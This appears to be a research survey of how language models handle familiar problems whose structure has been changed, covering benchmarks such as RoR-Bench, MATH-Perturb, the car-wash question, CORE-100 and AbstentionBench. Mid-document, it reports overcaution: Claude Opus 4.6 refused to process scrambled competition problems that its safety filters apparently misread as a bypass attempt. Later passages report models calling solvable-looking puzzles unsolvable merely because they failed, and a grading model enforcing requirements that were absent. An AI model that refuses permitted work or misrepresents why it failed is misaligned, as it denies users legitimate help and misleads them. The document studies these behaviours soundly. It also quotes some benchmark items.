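Seeing a related finding made the models more accurate when the finding carried over and less accurate when it did not. On pairs where the two results differed, the models gave the first study's result 44% of the time, about as often as they gave the right one. These averages include some very small models. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 81% of these pairs. Three economists who answered a small sample of the questions got 47% of the differing pairs right, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the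 same sample.

Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because two studies can reach different results through their methods or by chance even when the mechanism is the same in both settings, and a model could not tell this from a description of the second setting. Lee and colleagues also did not record which features of each setting decide whether a finding carries over, so we cannot tell from their results whether a model that answered correctly had identified the right features.

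## How language models handle familiar problems with an altered structure

It is often unclear why two economic studies disagree, so puzzles and exam questions are a cleaner test of whether a model notices a changed mechanism. An experimenter can take a problem that models already solve, change one fact, and know which methods still work.

### Changes that keep the method and changes that break it

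*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem about a girl called Alice, who has some brothers and some sisters, and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. This method still works when the numbers change. If she has 3 brothers and 2 sisters, the answer is 3, and if she has 2 brothers and 4 sisters, it is 5.

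*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alters familiar problems so that the usual method no longer works. In one original problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet, but the same calculation still gives 2.3 hours.

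The method works only if the gap between the cars is shrinking. A model that answers "2.3 hours" to the altered problem has missed an exception, even though the question includes the fact that rules the method out.

### Tests that break the familiar method

RoR-Bench, a collection by Yan and colleagues, has 158 pairs of written problems in Chinese and 57 pairs with pictures. Each pair has an original problem and an altered version, which had to change as few words as possible but require a different method. Changing only the numbers was not enough. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the original written problems and 30% of the altered ones, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 86% and 23%. The average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points.

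Part of that drop comes from choosing only originals that leading models could solve. The models might also have treated the altered wording as a typing mistake and answered the question the user seemed to mean. To check this, the researchers added a note saying that the problem was correct and that the model should read it literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41%, with no loss on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Pro improved from 21% to 32% on the altered problems but fell from 82% to 44% on the originals. With the note, models often became too strict about ordinary wording, for example disputing what it means for a game to be "fair". For Gemini, the note seems to have prevented some missed exceptions but caused many more false ones.

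Many of the picture problems use famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored 91% on the originals and 18% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63% and 38%. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were much more likely to name the illusion in their answers. Recognizing a familiar problem helped only when the problem had not been altered.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested both kinds of change on the same problems. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions, and had PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds write two new versions of each. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 18 models:

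| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The simple version measures how much a model loses when only the details of a problem change. GPT-4o lost 5 points on the simple version and another 23 on the hard one. All of o1-mini's 16.49-point loss came on the hard version.

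In one of the problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The original question is how likely the three are to be sitting side by side. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are side by side, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

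The hard versions also require more mathematics, so a model can fail them without misapplying a method. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at problems where a model had solved one of the easier versions but not the hard one. They read 20 such errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's (8 errors) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (5 errors) to a memorized method. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that misapplied methods account for less than half of the failures.

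When given the original problem and its solution before the hard version, large models solved many problems they had failed before, but also failed many they had solved. For most models, the net gain was less than 5 points.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". On 68 questions where this was now the right choice, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. The patient and diagnosis stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the original answer only needed to notice that it was missing. But choosing "none" also requires ruling out every other option with confidence, which is harder than picking the best one, so the drop does not measure reliance on recall alone.

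### Other reasons for a lower score

Some models fail on a problem after changes that should make no difference. When Nezhurina and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Alice problem with four sets of numbers, it was nearly always right with one set and nearly always wrong with another. The models they tested had no such trouble with control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so they could evidently read the problem and add. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, did better on average, but their accuracy also varied widely from one set of numbers to another.

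If new numbers alone can lower a score, a drop after a structural change may have little to do with the structure. MATH-Perturb's simple versions control for this. RoR-Bench has no such control, so its larger drops are harder to interpret.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered only the text of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They altered it in 14 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating the letters of two problems, and told the model how to undo each change. Accuracy fell by an average of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by as much as 55% for open models.

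Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 42%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the text as an attempt to bypass them. When refusals count as errors, the score does not show whether a model was confused or overcautious.

A model can also fail by recalling the answer to the original problem instead of applying any method. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants designed to keep the reasoning the same but change the solution. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the well-known solution. Among five open models, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most correct answers, 74, and Mistral 7B the fewest, 33.

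The familiar reasoning would have led the models to the right answer if they had gone through it again, so these errors are not missed exceptions. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, because the researchers made some of the variants as trivial as possible, and a trivial puzzle may not need the familiar reasoning.

To measure recall directly, *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of a riddle's words and recorded how closely they reproduced the rest. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they recalled well, but less likely to solve altered versions of them. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered version. At that higher level of recall, a model that would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time would solve it about 43% of the time. This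 is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if remembering the original answer makes models worse at solving the altered riddle.

Even when an answer clearly does not come from the altered text, its source can be unclear. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three leading models on altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Some answers contradicted the altered examples. The models may have memorized the published solutions or relied on patterns from better-known languages.

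### Whether models change their approach

A lower score on the hard versions of MATH-Perturb is often taken as a sign that models keep using the old method. In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) checked this by examining the written solutions. They divided each solution into steps and sorted these into 11 families of problem-solving strategy, such as splitting a problem into cases, working backward or looking for a pattern. They then compared each model's mix of strategies on the original problem with its mix on each new version.

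Their measure, *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If u and v are the shares of each strategy in the two solutions and m is their average, it is

D = ½ Σ u log₂(u/m) + ½ Σ v log₂(v/m).

The study covered six open models and 115 of the problems. All six were less accurate on the hard versions than on the simple ones, but they also changed their mix of strategies more on the hard versions. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones, and its mix of strategies diverged from the original by an average of 0.043 on the simple versions and 0.066 on the hard ones. The difference in divergence was already visible in the first five steps.

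For scale, suppose a model uses two strategies equally often on the original problem. A divergence of about 0.045 would correspond to a shift to 74% and 26%, and a divergence of about 0.068 to a shift to 79% and 21%. So the models changed their approach only somewhat more on the hard versions.

This is good evidence that models don't simply repeat the old solution, but weaker evidence that they notice what has changed. The strategy families are broad, and a model could split the round-table problem into new cases while still assuming that any three neighbours will work. Harder problems may also lead a model to check more or try more examples, which changes the mix of strategies even if the model never questions its method. Song and colleagues say that models may still reuse particular strategies where they don't fit.

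### Puzzles with no solution

Sometimes the change makes a problem unsolvable, as with the two cars. RoR-Bench has 32 such written problems, and no model scored above 15% on them. Yan and colleagues then added the note about literal reading and one worked example of an unsolvable problem to the prompt. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5's improvement is hard to judge without knowing how the same prompt affects solvable problems, because a model that has just seen an unsolvable example may be more likely to call any problem unsolvable.

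*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan et al., 2026) contains 5,250 altered puzzles from ten games, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, and 1,350 of them have no solution. The researchers sampled responses that correctly called a puzzle unsolvable and checked whether the reasoning justified the answer. The stronger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, usually gave a valid explanation. MiniMax-M1 more often answered "unsolvable" just because it had failed to find a solution. That answer is marked correct when the puzzle is unsolvable, but the model would presumably also give it for a solvable puzzle that was too hard for it.

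Most of the solvable puzzles in HardcoreLogic are harder than the originals, so lower scores on them are expected. One version of Minesweeper is an exception. A number normally shows how many neighbouring squares contain mines, but in this version it shows how many connected clusters the mines form. Liang and colleagues also added clues, so a solver program needed less searching than before. Even so, they estimate that the new rule lowered open models' accuracy by about 30 points. The models may have kept applying the ordinary rule, but tracking which mines are connected is also extra work.

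Experimenters can overlook a failed precondition too. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was a river crossing with several pairs, each consisting of an actor and an agent. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains, if there are N pairs and the boat holds k people, the puzzle has a solution only when

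k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1.

With a boat for three, five pairs can cross but six cannot. The Apple test included puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution. Adding a pair preserves the puzzle's structure only up to five pairs, although adding a sixth looks like the same kind of change. For the unsolvable puzzles, "this is impossible" is the right answer, but a grader that accepts only a valid list of moves will mark it wrong.

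The Apple researchers replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. Unsolvable puzzles therefore cannot explain the failures at three pairs. Those failures are also not evidence of a misapplied rule, because the three-pair puzzle is the standard form of the problem.

Critics also objected to another of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models did very well on it in a preliminary test that asked for a short program instead of a list of moves. The Apple researchers answered that models also fail early on a checkers puzzle with fewer moves. Neither side's evidence bears much on altered structure, because a longer puzzle with the same rules mainly tests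 whether a model can carry out many steps without a slip. (Questions that lack needed information are another case where the right response may be to decline.)

### Results on newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and none of the experiments includes the leading models of late 2026. Sensitivity to wording and numbers is the failure that has shrunk most clearly. GPT-4 could go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when the number of Alice's siblings changed, whereas GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 7% when researchers scrambled the whole text of much harder problems.

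Progress on problems with an altered structure is less even. In June 2026, the nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the changes. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do.

MATH-Perturb allows a comparison on identical problems. On the 115 that Song and colleagues used, o1-mini had scored 20 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones. The four strongest open models in their study scored between 10 and 24 points lower on the hard versions, even though each had at least 92% accuracy on the original problems. These models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better.

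Models do much better when someone tells them what has changed. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, altered the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication or adding a constant to every result. The table shows how often GPT-5 applied the new rules correctly:

| | No examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated | 19.8% | 87.2% |
| Rule stated | 83.7% | 96.4% |

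The first figure is no better than the score from using ordinary arithmetic, which gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions by coincidence. A sentence explaining the rule helped GPT-5 nearly as much as 512 examples, and it helped most of the weaker models more than the examples did.

GPT-5 could therefore usually set aside some of the most familiar rules once it was clear that they no longer applied. In the problem about the two cars, the model has to infer from the direction of travel that the usual method fails. Everyday questions can be harder still, because they may not state the requirement that rules out the usual answer.

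## Paired tests of whether a hidden requirement changes the answer

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Within days the AI company Opper tested 53 models on the same question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 of them recommended walking on the first try and only five recommended driving in all ten tries.

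The learned rule here is to walk short distances. It applies when only the person has to get there, but here the car has to get there too in order to be washed. The question doesn't state this requirement, so a model has to infer it from what it knows about car washes.

"Walk" is clearly a missed exception, but "drive" is harder to interpret. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, because it tends to choose the more cautious or laborious option, or because it learned the answer from online discussions of the puzzle. One way to detect the tendency is to ask a second question in which the car is not needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that relies on the requirement will switch to "walk" instead of answering "drive" again.

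### Selectivity

Two versions of a question that differ in one fact, which decides whether the rule applies, are *paired cases*. Li and colleagues calculate two shares from them:

p_A = how often the model sets the rule aside when the requirement is active

p_R = how often it sets the rule aside when the requirement has been removed.

For the car wash, both are shares of "drive" answers. The rate of missed exceptions is 1 − p_A, and the rate of false exceptions is p_R. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two shares:

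S = p_A − p_R.

It is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for a model whose answers do not depend on the requirement. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

[p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

A test that includes only questions with a requirement measures p_A alone. Subtracting the balanced accuracy gives the amount by which such a test overstates performance:

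p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2.

This is half the difference between the rate of false exceptions and the rate of missed ones. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. It scores 100% on the one-sided test, which is 50 points too high.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a less extreme case. On the most careful of Li and colleagues' tests, it set the rule aside 91.6% of the time when it should have and 30.6% of the time when it should not have. Its selectivity is therefore 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 80.5%. The one-sided score of 91.6% is 11.1 points higher than the balanced accuracy because the model wrongly set the rule aside more often (30.6%) than it wrongly kept it (8.4%). For a model that mostly missed exceptions, the one-sided score would be too low.

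Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so a developer still needs each error rate to work out the expected harm.

### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues began with a closer look at what sways the answer. For seven open models, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

A positive score favors walking. The questions covered distances from 10 metres to 100 km and asked about either a car wash or a coffee shop, where a customer does not need a car. For the coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, a model that takes into account the need to bring the car should prefer driving at every distance, so its score should stay flat and below zero.

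None of the curves was flat. Each model's car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as its coffee-shop curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower. The requirement made driving somewhat more attractive at any given distance without making distance irrelevant. The table shows the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive:

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash |
|---|---|---|
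| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-20B's score was 4.6 for the coffee shop and 2.7 for the car wash. If we consider only the two answers, the requirement raised the probability of "drive" from about 1% to about 6%. The same pattern appeared for buying fuel and replacing a flat tire.

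A hidden requirement can shift a model's preference enough to produce the right answer even if distance or price still affects that preference. GPT-OSS-120B preferred to drive to the car wash even from 10 metres away, but its preference still depended on distance. In another test, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper business that could not provide the service the user needed. Five of six models correctly avoided it at every price, but their scores still tended to move with price as they did when the cheaper business was suitable. Correct answers at a few distances or prices therefore do not show that a model treats the requirement as decisive.

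The models had to answer without writing anything first, so these scores measure their immediate preference and may understate how well the models do in ordinary use. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail the question are typically small or have their reasoning mode switched off.

### Five kinds of requirement

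To see whether the problem extends beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote the *Heuristic Override Benchmark* (HOB), a set of 500 questions about everyday choices. In each, a tempting feature such as a short distance or a low price favors one option, and most of the questions have an unstated requirement that rules it out. Fourteen models answered every question ten times. The table gives their average accuracy on the 142 basic questions with a requirement:

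| Requirement | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability: the chosen means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: the means must be in working order | A car with a flat tire is not fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope: the business must offer the service | A gas station does not repair tires | 83.9% |
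| Procedure: the timing and earlier steps must be right | The store is already closed | 81.7% |

The car-wash question is therefore a presence question, the hardest kind and the one on which models differed most. Llama 4 Scout answered 29% of the presence questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% correctly.

Nineteen of the scenarios also came in three versions that varied the strength of the tempting feature. Average accuracy was 70% when the feature was strong, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, and 84% when it was weak, such as a car wash two miles away. But many people would drive two miles for any errand, so a model can get the weak version right without considering the requirement.

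The first version of the paper reported that no model scored above 75% on HOB. That score is a poor measure of how often models notice a requirement, because it counted a question as correct only if all ten answers were right and it mixed questions that had a requirement with questions that did not. In the latest version, Li and colleagues use HOB only to show how widespread the problem is.

HOB also includes 141 rewritten questions without the requirement, but most of them change more than the requirement. In one pair, the user wants to wash the car before a road trip in the original and pick up a gift card for a friend's birthday in the rewrite. If a model changes its answer, the reason could be the errand, the birthday or the missing road trip. Li and colleagues therefore built a smaller set, CORE-100, with much more closely matched pairs.

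### How to build a valid pair

A good pair changes one fact and keeps the goal, the options and the rest of the wording the same. In the car wash example, the car might be at home in one version and already at the car wash in the other. In the example of the company with a new owner, the owner could be willing to cover the company's losses in one version but not in the other. A model that drops the spending rule whenever a prompt mentions a new owner would give the same answer to both versions, so its selectivity would be 0.

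In CORE-100, the two versions may differ in length by at most two words. The two versions in the median pair differ by about 2 word changes, compared with 18 in HOB. When Li and colleagues applied the limits on length and similarity to 100 of HOB's pairs, only 4 met them.

The change also has to reverse the right answer. To check this, Li and colleagues had five people from a pool of 22 trained raters judge each version. The researchers kept a pair if at least four of the five raters for each version agreed on the preferred action, and that action differed between the versions. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round, because seeing both would have revealed the point of the test. Two other people compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

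This removed 41 of the 141 candidates, many of them plausible. One rejected scenario wrongly assumed that household bleach is unsuitable for a swimming pool. Another assumed that jewelry stores do not replace watch batteries, but many do. In a third, the tempting option was to release software without testing it, and Li and colleagues concluded that no small edit could make that the preferred choice. Fifteen scenarios failed even after a rewrite, including the one based on HOB's main car-wash question.

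Researchers also need to finalize the pairs before they see how models answer them. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, discard pairs that contradict the result they expect. Li and colleagues registered their analysis plan in July 2026 and finalized the pairs in three batches, finishing each batch before collecting the models' answers to it.

The order of the options matters too, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. In CORE-100, the option that respects the requirement comes first in 43 scenarios and second in 57, and the order is the same in both versions of a pair. A model that always picks the first option would therefore have p_A = p_R = 0.43 and a selectivity of 0.

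### Ten models on 100 pairs

Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The table ranks them by selectivity and adds the human raters for comparison:

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank by p_A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 2 (tied) |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 | 2 (tied) |
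| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first on a one-sided test, with a perfect score, but it ranks fourth on the paired test because in 18.4% of its answers it respected requirements that were not there. DeepSeek R1 is second instead of fifth, while GPT-5.4 drops two places to ninth. With only 100 pairs, chance could easily explain a gap of two or three points between neighbouring models, but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

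The raters' selectivity is somewhat overstated because the same ratings determined which pairs to keep. Claude also drafted the questions, which might have helped the two Claude models in the comparison, although neither ranked first.

All ten models made more false exceptions than missed ones. Li and colleagues took each model's most common answer to each version, giving 1,000 model-pair combinations. Both answers were right in 720 of these. In 216 the model set the rule aside in both versions, and in 62 it applied the rule in both. GPT-OSS-120B was the most balanced, with 19 false exceptions and 14 missed ones. By the formula above, a one-sided test would overstate the balanced accuracy of all ten models by 4 to 11 points.

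Part of this imbalance may come from the questions, since the raters showed it too. They set the rule aside in 9.8% of the cases where it applied, and followed it in 3.5% of the cases where it did not. They also found the versions without a requirement less natural, with average ratings of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the versions with one. People seldom ask whether to walk or drive to a place where their car already is, and an odd question may lead a model to suspect a catch. But odd questions cannot explain all of the imbalance, because the weaker models made two to four times as many false exceptions as the raters on the same questions.

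The models missed exceptions most often on the presence questions, where they set the rule aside 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other four kinds. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right on 47% of presence questions with an active requirement and on all the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these presence questions right. False exceptions were about equally common for all five kinds of requirement, at 19% to 28%.

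To find out whether a reminder helps, Li and colleagues made two more versions of each question with an active requirement. One stated the relevant fact, for example that a couch is far too heavy to carry. The other added a neutral remark of similar length in the same place. Compared with the neutral remark, the stated fact raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by at most 7 for the rest. The neutral remark itself had almost no effect, so the improvement came from what the added words said and not from the extra text. (General prompts, such as an instruction to list the necessary conditions first, rarely improved selectivity.)

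### A judge that enforces absent requirements

In CORE-100, models choose between two labelled options, and a simple program reads the choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is narrower than real advice, in which a model can explain, hedge or ask a question. But free-form answers need a grader. Researchers often use another language model and commonly tell it what the question is testing.

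Li and colleagues checked how much that information matters. They took 480 answers whose choices the program had already read, 120 from each of the four versions, and had GPT-5.4 grade them twice. In the round where GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, its grades matched the program's on all 480.

In the other round, the instructions also described the scenario's requirement, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle. They included this description for every version of the scenario, even the one without the requirement. The judge still graded the other three versions perfectly. But of the 120 answers to the version without the requirement, 96 (80%) were correct, and the judge marked 95 of those 96 as wrong. Its grades would have put the models' accuracy on that version at about 1%.

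The judge's instructions described a requirement, and the judge applied it where it did not hold, which is the same error the test was meant to measure in other models. A study that used such a judge would report far too many false exceptions. Researchers can fix this by writing separate grading instructions for each version, or by reading the choices directly instead of using a judge.

HOB's judge had better instructions, which indicated when the requirement had been removed. Even so, two people who regraded some of its decisions agreed with it less often on questions without a requirement (75% and 87%) than on the others (89% to 97%).

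Results can also differ between studies for reasons other than this bias. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used a model to judge answers to similar pairs, collected in May 2026. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 69% of the versions with a requirement and 87% of those without, so most of its errors were missed requirements. On CORE-100 the pattern was reversed, with 87% right on versions with a requirement and 76% on those without. A judge that enforced absent requirements would have lowered the May study's score on versions without one, so this bias cannot explain the reversal, but differences in the questions or the answer format might. Which error a model tends to make may therefore depend on the test as well as on the model.

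### Newer models and a famous question

The ten models in CORE-100 are no longer the newest, and most of the evidence on newer models covers only one side of a pair. In an undated poll on its website, Opper put the car-wash question to 17 models, and 13, including GPT-5.5, said to drive. In another poll, Claude Fable 5 said to drive and called the question "a fun little logic trap", while Grok 4.3 recommended walking because the distance was so short.

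The apparent progress since February may reflect the question's fame. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says that people can no longer use it to trip up models because the models have learned it. A model that recognizes the puzzle can answer "drive" from memory and still fail a question about tires. Li and colleagues note that the same publicity may have raised p_A in their tests. Paired scoring only partly corrects for this, because it penalizes a memorized answer only if the model also gives it when the requirement is removed.

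Less familiar questions remain difficult. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that even Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in only 55% of questions they had selected for difficulty.

One answer in Opper's second poll recommended driving if the user was going to wash the car, and walking if the user only wanted to check prices, make a booking or buy supplies. This reply covers both versions of a pair and shows the user which fact determines whether to drive or walk. A forced choice between two options cannot record such an answer.

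## Questions with missing information or false premises

Some questions have no right answer as they stand. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash and it is unclear where the car is, the best response is to ask where it is. A model that picks an option anyway is applying a rule that works for nearly all exam questions, which is to calculate the one answer that follows from the given facts. The rule applies only when the facts determine exactly one answer.

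### Kinds of unanswerable question

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, state this precondition formally. If P is the set of premises in a question Q, and F(P, Q) is the set of answers that logically follow from them, a well-posed question has

|F(P, Q)| = 1.

A premise is essential if the question can't be answered without it. Suppose James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, for a total of 3 × 60 × 3 = 540 metres. If the question leaves out how often he runs, it has a *missing condition*, and the total is 180 metres times an unknown number. The spending rule has the same problem when a company's file doesn't mention who covers its losses, because we can't tell without more information whether the rule's precondition still holds.

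A question has a *false premise* when the precondition has definitely failed but the user believes it holds. One example is "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Someone might also ask how much the company with the generous owner must cut its spending after a bad year, when it doesn't have to cut anything. More information from the user would not help, so a model should correct the mistake instead of asking a question.

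A *contradiction* gives reasons both to apply a rule and to set it aside. Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025), in *DNR Bench*, use a recipe with 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, the frosting and the glaze share the rest equally, and the frosting uses 70 mL. After the batter, 80 mL is left, so an equal split gives the glaze 40 mL, but subtracting the frosting's 70 mL leaves only 10. The rule "divide by two" needs equal shares, which the text both states and contradicts. Only the person who wrote the recipe can say which statement is wrong. (In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so again there isn't exactly one answer.)

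Other questions have no known answer yet, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics, and adding detail to the question would not help. An answer is *outdated* if it was right when the model learned it but has changed since, as the latest audience score of a television series might. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of such questions, also includes matters of opinion and questions whose meaning is unclear, such as when "we" last missed a basketball tournament.

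These kinds of questions overlap. For example, *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist, so its questions contain a false premise. It found that models' behavior on these questions is a good predictor of their behavior on rare but real concepts.

The confidence scores described earlier estimate whether a particular answer is right. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which tested five small open models, reports that separating answerable from unanswerable questions requires a different signal.

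### Scoring abstention

Most tests report *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that never answers gets perfect recall, so researchers also need other measures. *Precision* is the share of a model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. The *false-unknown rate* is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. *Dr. No* (2026) reports *dual accuracy*, which credits a model for a pair of questions only if it answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one.

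Suppose a test has 100 such pairs. One model replies "I don't know" to everything. Another abstains on 80 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones. It states the gap correctly 60 times and handles both versions correctly in 70 pairs.

| Measure | Always abstains | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | 89% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of recall and precision) | 67% | 84% |
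| False-unknown rate | 100% | 10% |
| Gap stated correctly, out of all unanswerable questions | 0% | 60% |
| Dual accuracy | 0% | 70% |

Even F1, which is meant to balance the two errors, is fairly high (67%) for the useless model that always abstains. Recall minus the false-unknown rate, which corresponds to selectivity in the car-wash tests, is more informative. It is 0 for that model and 0.70 for the other.

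Precision also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have had 45% precision. If unanswerable questions were rare, like the companies whose owners cover their losses, precision would be much lower, but the false-unknown rate would stay the same.

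Few tests check whether a model correctly identifies what information is missing. If the question about James omits how often he runs, and a model replies that it needs the length of each sprint, it has abstained but misread the question. It would get full credit for recall, even though the user still wouldn't know what to add.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. They took 17 from earlier research and made the other three from popular math and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. They tested 20 models, most from 2024.

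A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. Saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, pointing out a false assumption and giving an answer with enough caveats all counted. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is reassuring. However, its instructions included the label for whether the model *should* abstain, with a warning that the label might be wrong. A similar hint badly distorted a judge's grades in the car-wash research, so a judge without the label would have been safer.

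The table shows average recall and average accuracy on answerable questions for six of the models. The second and fourth models are versions of the first and third that developers trained further to reason step by step.

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
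| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
| o1 | 66% | 80% |

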